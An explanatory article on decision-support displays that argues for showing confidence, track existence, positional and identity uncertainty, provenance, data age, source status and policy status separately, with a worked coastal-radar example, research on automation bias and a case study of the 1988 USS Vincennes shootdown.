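# Decision-support displays: showing confidence, provenance, data age and policy status separately

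## What a decision-support display shows, and why operators misread it

A decision-support display shows an operator information about a situation from sensors, databases and models, and often recommends an action. Air-defence crews use such displays to tell airliners from attackers, pilots use them to steer around storms, and hospital staff use them to find patients who are getting worse. Some of the software is recent artificial intelligence and some is decades-old automation, but operators misread both in similar ways, often because one symbol or number stands for several different facts.

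An invented air-defence screen shows a red diamond on a map, with the label "Hostile, 90%" beside it and the recommendation "Engage" below. The operator cannot see the steps that produced these. A radar received an echo, and detection software recorded it because it exceeded a threshold. Tracking software joined that detection to earlier ones to form a track, the system's running estimate of one object. A classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, compared the track's speed and height with a database of aircraft and flight plans and assigned the label. The recommendation came from a set of rules about when the crew may use force. A fault at any of these steps can occur without changing anything on the screen.

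### The signals, and the question each one answers

| Signal | Question | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | Did something trigger the detector? | The score that a sensor or classifier attaches to one detection |
| Track existence | Is there an object? | The probability that a track corresponds to a real object at all |
| Positional uncertainty | Where is it? | How far the object may be from its symbol, usually shown as an ellipse |
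| Identity uncertainty | What is it? | How probability spreads over the possibilities, such as friend, neutral or hostile |
| Provenance | Where did this value come from? | The sensor, database, person or model behind a value, and the steps in between |
| Data age | How old is it? | The time since the observation of the world, as opposed to the time since the file or screen changed |
| Source status | Is the source working? | Whether a sensor, link or database is working, degraded, failed or not consulted |
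| Model version | Which model produced it? | The exact release of the model, with its settings |
| Policy status | May we act? | Whether the rules and approvals in force permit the action, who decided that, and when |

A display answers several separate questions about an object, and a good answer to one is often a poor answer to another. Rough sea can return a single strong echo, so detector confidence is high while the probability of a real object stays low. A crew can be certain that an aircraft is there and know its position to within a few hundred metres without knowing whose it is. A map that refreshes every second can still show an hour-old observation.

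Source status matters most where the screen is empty. Summers, Jones and Flo (2005), in *Increasing Situational Awareness by Visualizing Uncertainty*, divided the battlefield into areas that no sensor covers, areas with coverage and no reported threat, and areas with reported threats. The first two look the same on a map that shows only threats, but an evacuation route should sensibly go only through areas with coverage and no reported threat.

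Unlike everything else in the table, policy status is not evidence about the object. A commander's approval to engage does not make an aircraft more likely to be hostile, and the rules may forbid attacking an aircraft even when nobody doubts that it is hostile.

Several research groups have drawn up similar lists. In *The Role of Meta-Information in C2* [command and control] *Decision-Support Systems*, Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2006) use "meta-information" to mean qualifiers of information, such as its uncertainty, recency and pedigree. They analysed how people make decisions in five fields, from army intelligence to wildfire management. Intelligence analysts weighed a source's credibility against the confidence the source expressed, since an unreliable informant can be very sure of himself. A platoon commander might need to know how recent a report of downed power lines was before sending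 large vehicles down a road. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town had to judge whether the fire-spread model was valid. Pfautz and colleagues concluded that existing systems too often display such qualifiers badly or omit them. Their method identifies what people reason about, but does not measure how many wrong decisions a missing time stamp causes.

Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, list eleven types of uncertainty from the literature. Their "lineage" is close to provenance and their "currency" to data age, and they also list accuracy, completeness and the credibility of the source. Their list does not include permission to act, which is not a form of uncertainty but still appears on the operator's screen. They also observe that most visualisation techniques rest on the assumption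 that the data contain no uncertainty.

### Why designers merge the signals

Designers have good reasons to merge the values into one colour code. Forty tracks with nine values each make 360 entries on one screen. A crew with two minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft cannot read them all, and a small cockpit or handheld display has no room for them. Operators also need less training to learn one colour code than to learn nine scales and how they interact.

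Summers and colleagues, who worked for a visualisation-software company and a US Air Force laboratory, built their design around this problem. They cite a US Army field manual that lists "too much information" as one of the four sources of the fog of war, along with poor information, misinterpretation and conflicting information. Their example is a map that is nearly unreadable with the air-defence and intelligence-collection layers both switched on, although each layer is clear enough alone. Extra qualifiers can do similar harm. Chung and Wark report a target-identification experiment in which performance was worse with written notes of confidence than with a graphic symbol alone.

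Merging two kinds of information in one symbol can also be good graphic design. Pfautz and colleagues describe an arrow that shows the heading of a wind or ocean current. The width of the arrowhead varies with the uncertainty of the heading, so viewers see both at once. The researchers add that nobody had evaluated such symbols systematically.

A more basic argument for combining the signals is that the crew will eventually take one action. If the software does not combine the signals, the operator has to do it mentally, under stress and by rule of thumb. Software that weighed every signal correctly would need to display only the action. But its calculation may omit something that matters, or an input may fail without the software detecting it, and the recommendation will look the same.

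Summers and colleagues proposed a compromise in which each icon can carry a time stamp and a confidence value, and an operator who selects an area gets a list of the sources behind it. This saves a great deal of space, but operators find a bad source only if they already have some reason to open the list. Decluttering can even add uncertainty because, as Chung and Wark point out, software that groups nearby objects into one symbol leaves the picture incomplete.

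### Relying on an aid too much or too little

Appropriate reliance means following an aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For example, an operator relying on an aid appropriately would reject a "hostile" label on an airliner but accept one on an incoming missile.

An operator who accepts both labels overrelies on the aid, and one who rejects both underrelies on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these failures misuse and disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A remedy for one failure can worsen the other, because a warning that makes crews more sceptical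 of a bad navigation system can also make them more sceptical of a good one.

An operator can be highly accurate with an aid without relying on it appropriately. If the aid is right about 90 contacts in 100, an operator who accepts all its advice will be right 90% of the time without ever telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where the person's first judgement differs from the aid's advice. When the person is wrong at first and the aid is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the aid's answer. When the person is right at first and the aid is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the original answer. An operator who switches to the right answer in 15 of 20 cases has a relative AI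 reliance of 0.75. If the same operator keeps the right answer in only 2 of 8 cases where the aid is wrong, relative self-reliance is 0.25, which indicates overreliance.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. One can occur without the other, for instance when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting an aid's output instead of checking other available evidence. For example, a navigation aid recommends a turn to port, where the chart shows rocks, and the officer makes the turn without looking at the chart.

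In *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA, Skitka measured the bias with a simple flight simulation. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls it an omission error when people miss a problem because the aid did not report it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Following one of these was a commission error. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

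The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67% of events, against 83.68% for students without it, which counts in favour of a display that simply recommends an action. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% for both announcements and directives, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did attaching the word "Verify" to each directive, perhaps because a prompt that accompanies every directive gives no clue about which one to check. Training that explained the bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010),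 however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which appears in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who knew about the bias followed more than two wrong directives in six on average.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier labels 100 aircraft "Hostile, 90%", about 90 of them should be hostile. If only 60 are, the classifier is overconfident, and its 90% score is not a probability.

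Lee and See use the same word for a different match, between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Their term "functional specificity" describes trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. An experienced operator may have good reason to trust the tracking software and doubt the classifier, but can't apply that distinction to a single percentage for the whole system.

### Which remedy?

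Even with perfect calibration, ten of the hundred labels marked 90% are wrong. An operator who sees only "Hostile, 90%" can accept or reject all hundred, but cannot tell which ten are wrong. To rely on the labels appropriately, the operator needs information that varies from case to case, and the other signals are the obvious place to look for it.

Suppose the label on the red diamond falls from 90% to 60%. If the last observation is old, the crew should wait for the next radar sweep or ask for one. If a sensor has failed, waiting won't help, and the crew needs to use a different sensor. If the radar is working but the aircraft's identity is in doubt, a radio call may settle the matter. If nobody has tested the classifier on this type of aircraft, the crew should disregard its percentage. If the crew lacks approval, more observation won't supply it, and somebody has to telephone the commander.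 The label shows 60% in all of the first four cases, and in the last the percentage has no bearing on approval.

Pfautz and colleagues cite earlier research that found five ways people cope with uncertainty: they collect more information, fill the gaps with assumptions, weigh the pros and cons, head off trouble by preparing for it, or suppress the uncertain information. The sensible choice depends on what is wrong with the information. They also leave open whether people reason about the recency of information in the same way as its certainty. If people reason about the two differently, a display that folds age into a confidence score removes information that operators could have used.

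Separate signals help operators see which remedy the situation needs, which merged signals hide. But they also take more attention, which is scarce at the moments when the answer matters. Skitka's results give reason to doubt that separation is enough. Her students had gauges and a map on the same screen as the aid and knew that both were accurate, yet they followed the aid in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong. Other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect, and 20 of their 22 studies used novices, who may not behave like a trained crew. Separate signals are worth the display space only if operators look at the right one in time and act differently because of it.

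## One radar contact, worked through in numbers

A coastal air-defence radar sweeps its area every 15 seconds. It detects a contact about 80 km out to sea on three sweeps, at 14:02:00, 14:02:15 and 14:02:30, and misses it on the next two. At 14:03:00 the crew still has a symbol on the screen, but the last observation behind it is 30 seconds old. The contact is fictional and its figures are round, but the formulas are standard in probability and target tracking.

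### The first alarm

On this radar, 90% of echoes from aircraft exceed the detection threshold and cause an alarm, and so do 5% of echoes from waves, birds and rain. Only 1% of all echoes come from aircraft. (Real radars have far lower false-alarm rates, but they also examine far more echoes.)

Out of 10,000 echoes, 100 come from aircraft, and 90 of those cause an alarm. The other 9,900 cause 495 alarms. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

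P(aircraft | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The detector raises an alarm for 90% of aircraft, but the crew needs to know what share of alarms come from aircraft. If the software prints "0.90" beside the alarm, the number may be accurate as the detection rate but six times too high as the probability that an aircraft is there.

The 15% also depends on the share of echoes that come from aircraft and on the false-alarm rate, both of which can change while the echo's strength stays the same. On a busy air route, where one echo in ten comes from an aircraft, the same alarm is right 67% of the time. Over the quiet stretch of sea, it is right only 8% of the time if rain doubles the false-alarm rate.

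### Is anything there?

An alarm that is probably false is still worth following up, so the tracking software starts a tentative track with an existence probability of 0.15 and waits for the next sweep.

The software does the same for hundreds of other alarms, most of them false. Each resulting track has an estimated position and speed, whether or not a real object produced it. Petersen and Beard (2021), in *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups*, a tutorial on one family of trackers, explain that the software must therefore also estimate how likely each track is to represent a real target. It deletes tracks with a low probability and confirms those with a high one.

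Simple trackers assign at most one new echo to each track and delete the track when its echoes, taken together, become too unlikely. Petersen and Beard point out that this identifies tracks to remove but not which remaining track represents the target. The sequential probability ratio test instead compares how likely the echoes would be if all of them came from the target with how likely they would be if all of them were false. It then confirms the track, rejects it or waits for more data.

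Neither method works when several echoes near the predicted position could belong to the same track. A probabilistic data association filter updates a separate copy of the track with each candidate echo, then merges the copies, weighting each by how likely it is. In 1994, Musicki, Evans and Stankovic extended the filter to also calculate the probability that the object exists, and called the result integrated probabilistic data association.

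The existence calculation is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the object exists divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.15 corresponds to odds of about 0.18. Two quantities determine how the odds change on each sweep:

- *d* is the chance that a real object would have produced a detection within the gate, the area around the predicted position where the tracker looks for the next echo. For this contact it is 0.8, a little below the detector's 90%, because some real echoes fall outside the gate.
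- *r* compares how strongly the track predicts an echo at the exact spot where one appeared with how often false echoes appear there.

A sweep with one echo in the gate multiplies the odds by 1 − *d* + *dr*. At 14:02:15 an echo appears close to the predicted position, where it is 8.5 times as likely to come from the aircraft as from clutter, so *r* = 8.5. The multiplier is 0.2 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 7, which raises the odds to 1.27 and the probability to 0.56. An equally good echo at 14:02:30 raises the probability to 0.90. The software confirms tracks above 0.85, so the crew now sees a solid symbol.

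At 14:02:45 the gate is empty. That is certain to happen if there is no object, leaving false echoes aside, and has a probability of 1 − *d* if there is one. False echoes are equally likely either way, so they cancel out. Writing *p* for the old existence probability, the new one is:

(1 − *d*)*p* / (1 − *dp*) = (0.2 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 0.64

A second miss, at 14:03:00, reduces the probability to 0.26, and a third would reduce it to 0.07. If the software deletes tracks below 0.10, the symbol stays solid while the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.26, then vanishes on the third miss. The crew sees the symbol disappear suddenly, although the evidence had been weakening for 45 seconds.

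This calculation ignores the chance that the aircraft lands or leaves the area between sweeps. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) describes a multi-target version of the algorithm that models existence as a Markov chain, in which the state at each sweep depends only on the state at the previous one. If 2% of existing aircraft leave between sweeps and no new ones appear, the probability of existence falls to 0.60 after the first miss and 0.22 after the second, instead of 0.64 and 0.26. The correction is small at this sweep rate.

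The value of *d* matters much more. Near the edge of coverage, where the radar might detect a real aircraft only 30% of the time, two misses would reduce existence from 0.90 to 0.82. If the radar fails and the tracker receives a fault message, *d* is zero and existence stays at 0.90. Without that message, the tracker continues to use 0.8, and the broken radar produces the same fall to 0.26 as an empty sky. Interpreting the fall in existence therefore requires knowing the status of the source.

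Detector confidence and existence can move in opposite directions. Suppose a strong echo appears at the far edge of the gate in rough sea, where false echoes are twice as likely as one from the aircraft. Then *r* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.6, so the track's existence drops from 0.90 to 0.84 even though the detector has found something.

### Where is it?

When the radar misses a contact, the tracker moves the symbol along at the last estimated speed and heading. At 14:02:30 the position has a standard deviation of 100 m, and the speed in each direction has one of 10 m/s. A speed error of 10 m/s becomes a position error of 300 m after 30 seconds. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

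√(100² + (10 × 30)²) = √100,000 ≈ 316 m

After 15 seconds the position uncertainty is about 180 m, and after a minute it would be 608 m. For the first few seconds most of it comes from the original position error, and after that it grows almost in proportion to the time since the last detection.

A circle with a radius of one standard deviation would contain the aircraft only 39% of the time, assuming the errors are equal in both directions and follow a normal distribution. A 95% circle needs a radius of about 770 m. If a display draws an ellipse without saying which percentage it represents, the crew could misjudge the position uncertainty by a factor of more than two.

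Both circles are also based on the assumption that the aircraft is flying straight. If an aircraft travelling at 250 m/s began a gentle turn of one degree per second at 14:02:30, it would be about 1.9 km from its symbol by 14:03:00, or roughly six standard deviations away. Trackers usually allow for manoeuvres by adding uncertainty at each step, but the amount depends on a guess about what the pilot will do.

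Radar measurements can also have systematic errors. The second edition of ISO 23150, *Road vehicles* (2023), is a standard for sensors in automated cars. It distinguishes precision, how closely repeated measurements agree with one another, from trueness, how closely their average agrees with a reference value. A radar whose aerial points one degree off its recorded direction will place a contact at 80 km about 1.4 km to one side on every sweep. Its measurements agree closely with one another, so an ellipse calculated from their scatter will be small but in the wrong place.

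Positional uncertainty describes where the object is if it exists, so it can't replace the probability that it exists. When the tracker accounts for a radar failure, the probability of existence stays at 0.90 while the standard deviation of the position grows to 316 m. Conversely, if a wind turbine returns an echo on every sweep, the tracker can locate it to within a few metres even though there is no aircraft.

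The two values do affect each other later. By 14:03:15 the standard deviation will have grown to 461 m, and the area containing the same share of possible positions will be about six and a half times as large as after a 15-second gap. More false echoes will fall within that area, and the track will give any particular spot a lower probability. If the density of false echoes stays the same and the radar's measurement error is small, *r* falls from 8.5 to about 1.3. A new echo close to the predicted position would then raise existence only from 0.26 to about 0.3, whereas an equally central echo after one 15-second gap multiplied the odds by seven. Some of this drop in the echo's effect comes from waiting, so a crew that wants another look should ask for it early.

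### Whose is it?

Before 14:02:30, the classifier compares the contact's speed, height and route with known aircraft and flight plans. It assigns probabilities of 0.50 to friend, 0.28 to neutral and 0.22 to hostile. These add up to one because they are calculated assuming there is an aircraft.

At 14:02:30 the crew sends an electronic challenge that only friendly military aircraft have the equipment to answer, and gets no reply. A friend fails to reply 10% of the time, because of a fault or a wrong code, while neutral and hostile aircraft never reply. To update the identity, the software multiplies the probability of each identity by the chance that an aircraft of that kind would not reply, then divides each result by their sum, 0.55.

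| Identity | Before | Chance of no reply | Product | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Neutral | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Hostile | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The probability of "hostile" has nearly doubled, although silence doesn't help distinguish a hostile aircraft from an airliner. Silence made "friend" less likely, which raised the other two probabilities in proportion, so the ratio of neutral to hostile is still 28 to 22. A display that shows only "Hostile, 40%" would hide that neutral is still the most likely explanation.

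If the crew had never sent the challenge, the original probabilities would stand. *Asterix category 062* (2025), a message format for exchanging air-traffic tracks, includes a field for the military identification system Mode 5, with separate codes for no interrogation, a friendly target, an unknown target and no reply. If a display showed both "no interrogation" and "no reply" as a blank, operators could not tell a 22% chance of "hostile" from a 40% one.

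The two missed sweeps leave the identity probabilities unchanged. A miss has a probability of 0.2 whether the aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile, so for each miss the software multiplies all three numbers by 0.2 and then divides them by their total, which has shrunk by the same factor. The results are still 0.09, 0.51 and 0.40. The crew may now be unsure whether the aircraft exists, but the misses give no new information about whose it would be.

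This depends on all three kinds of aircraft being equally easy to detect. Suppose the radar would detect a hostile aircraft only 40% of the time, because it flies low to avoid detection. Then a miss is three times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for the other two kinds, and one miss raises the probability of "hostile" from 0.40 to 0.67. The probability that the aircraft exists would also fall less, since a hidden aircraft would explain the empty gate. The people who built the detection model therefore have to determine whether a missed sweep is evidence about identity, and a display designer can't settle it by drawing the two values separately.

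### What one combined score hides

A designer could multiply existence by the probability of "hostile" to get a single threat score. The result is a legitimate probability, the chance that an aircraft is there and is hostile, and it could be a reasonable way to decide which of forty contacts to look at first. For the contact off the coast it changes like this:

| Time | Radar | Existence | Position s.d. | Hostile, if real | Combined score |
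|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14:02:30 | Detection | 0.90 | 100 m | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 14:02:45 | Miss | 0.64 | 180 m | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 14:03:00 | Miss | 0.26 | 316 m | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The score falls from 0.36 to 0.11 because the radar has lost sight of the aircraft. If the aircraft is still there, it's as likely to be hostile as before, but an operator who sees the score fall might conclude that it now looks less hostile.

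Two contacts can also have the same score for opposite reasons. If the radar had detected the coastal contact a fourth time, its probability of existing would have risen to 0.98. With "hostile" at 0.40, its score would have been 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392. A second contact is a faint, very fast return just above the waves. It may well be clutter, so its probability of existing is only 0.40, but if it is real it is almost certainly a missile, so "hostile" is 0.98. Its score is also 0.392.

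Another radar sweep would change the first contact's score only slightly. With the same multipliers as before, a detection would raise it to 0.40 and a miss would lower it to 0.36. The second contact's score would rise to 0.81 after a detection or fall to 0.12 after a miss. A perfect identification would usually change the first contact's score more, moving it to 0.98 or zero. In 98 cases out of 100, it would raise the second contact's score only from 0.392 to 0.40.

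The crew therefore needs to identify the first contact, for example by radio or by sending a fighter to look, and to check the second again with a sensor. If the display shows 0.392 for both, the crew has no reason to treat them differently, and with a missile approaching it could use its remaining seconds on a radio call. Software could instead recommend the action that would change the score most, but to calculate this it would have to track existence and identity separately. A designer who shows only the recommendation is therefore choosing to hide values the system already has.

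### How data standards keep the values apart

Engineers who connect sensors to computers have faced the same problem. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), the first edition of ISO 23150, specifies what a car's radars, cameras and other sensors send to the fusion unit, the computer that combines their data into a model of the surroundings. For each object that might move, the interface has separate signals for existence probability, classification type and confidence in that type. Position and position error also have separate signals. The fusion unit can therefore receive a message that something is almost certainly in the road, within a known distance of a given point, without any firm indication of whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

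The standard also gives each detection its own existence probability, separate from the object's. The two correspond to the coastal radar's first alarm and its confirmed track. The standard lists the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value as three signals for the sensor's general performance. These would be 90%, 5% and 15% for the coastal detector. A fusion unit that received only the first would have the same incomplete information as the operator who saw "0.90" beside the alarm.

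The 2021 list has separate time stamps for measurements and predictions, a sensor ID, and signals for defects and blocked sensors. The 2023 edition added ways to link an object to the detections it was derived from, which is a form of provenance. In June 2026 ISO replaced that edition with a series. *Road vehicles* (2026) covers the object-level interfaces, and another part covers sensor performance, health and calibration.

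Air-traffic tracks follow a similar pattern. EUROCONTROL (2025), the European air-traffic management organisation, lists separate message categories for track data and sensor status. *Asterix category 062* has separate flags for whether a track is confirmed or tentative and whether it is coasting, meaning that its last update is older than a set limit. It also gives the age of the last detection by each type of sensor, and separate ages for items such as height and heading. *Asterix expansion 062* (2023) adds a list of the sensors that contributed to a track.

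These ages need careful labels. *Asterix category 062* counts "track age" from the start of the track, so at 14:03:00 the coastal contact has a track age of 60 seconds, although its last radar detection is 30 seconds old. A high track age is usually reassuring, because the tracker has followed the object for some time, but a high detection age is a warning. "Age: 60 s" alone could mean either. The radar age fields also have a maximum of 63.75 seconds, which stands for that value or anything above it, so a detection from two minutes ago looks the same as one from an hour ago.

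One flag in the air-traffic format marks a potentially false track. Systems can use it when a check suggests that someone has faked the position reports that aircraft broadcast. A faked report may contain an exact position and a plausible flight number for an aircraft that does not exist, so a track can have small positional uncertainty and an apparently clear identity even when the probability that the aircraft exists is near zero. But the format leaves it to each local system whether and how to show controllers the flag. Another flag marks tracks that the software created or updated from a flight plan because no surveillance data were available. Without it, a controller could mistake a planned position for an observed one.

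Both standards show that calculating and transmitting the values separately is practical. They are weaker evidence about displays, since ISO 23150 connects one machine to another. ISO says the standard is meant to minimise development effort and make development and validation work easier to reuse. Operators, unlike fusion units, get tired if they have to process dozens of fields per object, and experiments on showing an aid's confidence have had mixed results. The existence of a field is therefore not a reason to put it on the main screen.

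### The full record

ISO 23150 also leaves two of the signals from the first section largely uncovered. Its interface version number identifies the format of the message, which can stay the same while the classification software changes. The 2021 list contains no signal for whether the rules permit an action. A record for the coastal contact has to include both:

| Signal | Record at 14:03:00 |
|---|---|
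| Detector confidence | An isolated alarm is right 15% of the time; no alarm on the last two sweeps |
| Track existence | 0.26, down from 0.90 at 14:02:30 |
| Positional uncertainty | Standard deviation 316 m, assuming straight flight |
| Identity uncertainty | Friend 0.09, neutral 0.51, hostile 0.40, if the object exists |
| Provenance | Position: three detections by radar A, then prediction. Identity: classifier, flight plans and one unanswered challenge |
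| Data age | Last detection 30 seconds ago; flight plans copied at 11:00, three hours ago |
| Source status | Radar A and the identification system working; radar B switched off |
| Model version | Classifier 4.2, with settings for peacetime traffic |
| Policy status | Engagement forbidden without positive identification, by order of the duty commander at 13:40 |

The model version matters because the identity figures started from the classifier's estimate. If version 4.1, with settings for wartime traffic, had put the contact at 0.40 friend, 0.15 neutral and 0.45 hostile, "hostile" would have been 0.70 instead of 0.40 after the same unanswered challenge. Two command posts with different versions could argue about the aircraft for some time before anyone noticed that the software caused the disagreement.

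The copy of the flight plans is also a weak point because it lacks any plan filed after 11:00. An airliner that took off at noon could therefore look like an aircraft with no plan. Refreshing the copy might shift the probability from hostile to neutral without any new observation of the aircraft.

With a 0.26 probability that the contact exists, the crew's best next step is probably to switch on radar B. A radio call is also worth making, since it takes little effort and an answer could settle both existence and identity. Silence would be harder to interpret, because there may be nobody to answer. If the commander lifted the restriction at 14:03:05, the crew would have permission to fire at a contact that probably does not exist and, if it does, is more likely neutral than hostile.

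## USS Vincennes, 1988, and the display the US Navy tested afterwards

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, displays and missiles, tracked the aircraft's position accurately, but the crew were wrong about what it was and whether it was climbing or descending.

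Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and reviews by two of his superiors, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both reviewers thought the ship's captain, Will Rogers, acted reasonably given what his crew told him, but they disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered.

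### Seven minutes

The flight left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship lean sharply. The crew decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after first detecting the airliner, but only about four minutes after Rogers learned of a possible threat.

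The contact's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile". This matched a regional directive under which ships labelled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The label looked like a judgement about the aircraft, but it came largely from this policy. Crist later ordered the directive corrected.

The label soon changed to "F-14". Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so the crew had to judge it, and they relied mainly on a code from a transponder, a radio that answers electronic identification requests. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship's main system recorded only a Mode III code, 6760, from the airliner. But early in the flight a separate console registered the Mode II code 1100, which the crew had learned to associate with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor announced an F-14. One officer suggested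 that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the label.

The airliner was not sending a Mode II code. On that console, the operator set the distance from which to accept replies, and this setting did not follow the selected aircraft as it moved. The supervisor had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so the Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, although the investigators could not confirm this. The code appeared only in the first minutes, but the "F-14" label did not show that it was based on one old reply of uncertain origin.

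Rogers received correct reports of the aircraft's altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the command team, began reporting a descent. The ship's data tapes show that the aircraft was climbing steadily and was above 13,000 feet, about nine miles away, when Rogers gave the order to fire. The investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and that order.

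The commanders' main displays were four flat screens, each 42 inches square. They showed every contact as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction, and operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters. But the screens could not show altitude in real time. To see it, the crew had to select a track and read a number on a smaller read-out at their own console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to remember an earlier number and compare the two.

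Rogers had selected the gunboats on his own display, and he usually left the read-out to operators with more training in using it. He relied on the anti-air warfare officer beside him, who had a read-out directly in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. The officer told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who made the report. The error is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the computer had the right altitude and the officers relied on each other's reports instead.

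A crew under less pressure may have read the same contact correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, data from the nearby frigate Sides match the climb and the Mode III code. The Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired.

The mistake also persisted after the engagement, when the crew of the Vincennes told their superiors that the aircraft had been descending. Crowe repeated the claim in public. He said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, flying faster than 500 mph and outside its normal air corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a speed of 400 to 475 mph.

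### Stress or the wrong track?

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit and misperceives the rest. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation because the coordinator's own read-out would have shown the aircraft climbing.

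That is true only if the coordinator had selected the right aircraft. Rogers later argued that the crew had a problem with track numbers and that a second aircraft was involved. Crews refer to each contact by a number, and the number can change when ships combine their radar pictures. If an airliner's old number passes to a descending aircraft, an officer who asks about that number will get accurate data for the descending aircraft instead of the airliner.

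In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the altitudes and times that witnesses remembered with the ship's recorded data. She concluded that the pattern supported Rogers's account, that the main cause was a failure to tell two aircraft apart, and that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. But she relied on unclassified records and on interviews with Rogers, who had a strong interest in the answer. Remembered altitudes also can't establish which track an operator had selected.

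The tapes show the aircraft's climb and its Mode III code, and the investigators accepted that the console had registered Mode II. That the crew confused track numbers is still a hypothesis. Scenario fulfilment is also a hypothesis, which the medical team inferred after the hearings closed.

The likely cause of the error depends largely on how many people independently saw a descent. The US Department of Defense report mentions three crew members who supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached the conclusion on their own. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) cites a later count of five people at separate displays. If all five read a descent independently, stress is unlikely to have made each of them misread a climb, and a shared mistake about the track number becomes more plausible. If four of them were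 repeating the coordinator, who was yelling by the end, one person's error would be enough to explain all five reports.

### Errors in the simulator

Crowe recommended testing a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

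The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), prompted by the Vincennes incident and the 1987 attack on the frigate Stark. Stark's captain did not fire on an approaching aircraft because he thought it was harmless, and he lost members of his crew. Because the two captains made opposite mistakes, a display that only made crews slower to fire would have been a poor remedy.

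*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports on ten pilot teams that each worked through three scenarios in a laboratory copy of a cruiser's combat centre. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship and did not answer warnings. Expert observers recorded 148 errors, or about five per run. The most common error was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times, 18 of them in one scenario. Teams failed to act on information from their own members in 21 cases and failed to verify a reported track in six.

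In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one, including when they ordered action against the possible threat. Naval teams therefore do make the mistake Rogers described, although this does not show that his crew made it. Some of the laboratory errors may have come from unfamiliar equipment, since the teams had about an hour of training on it and improved from one scenario to the next.

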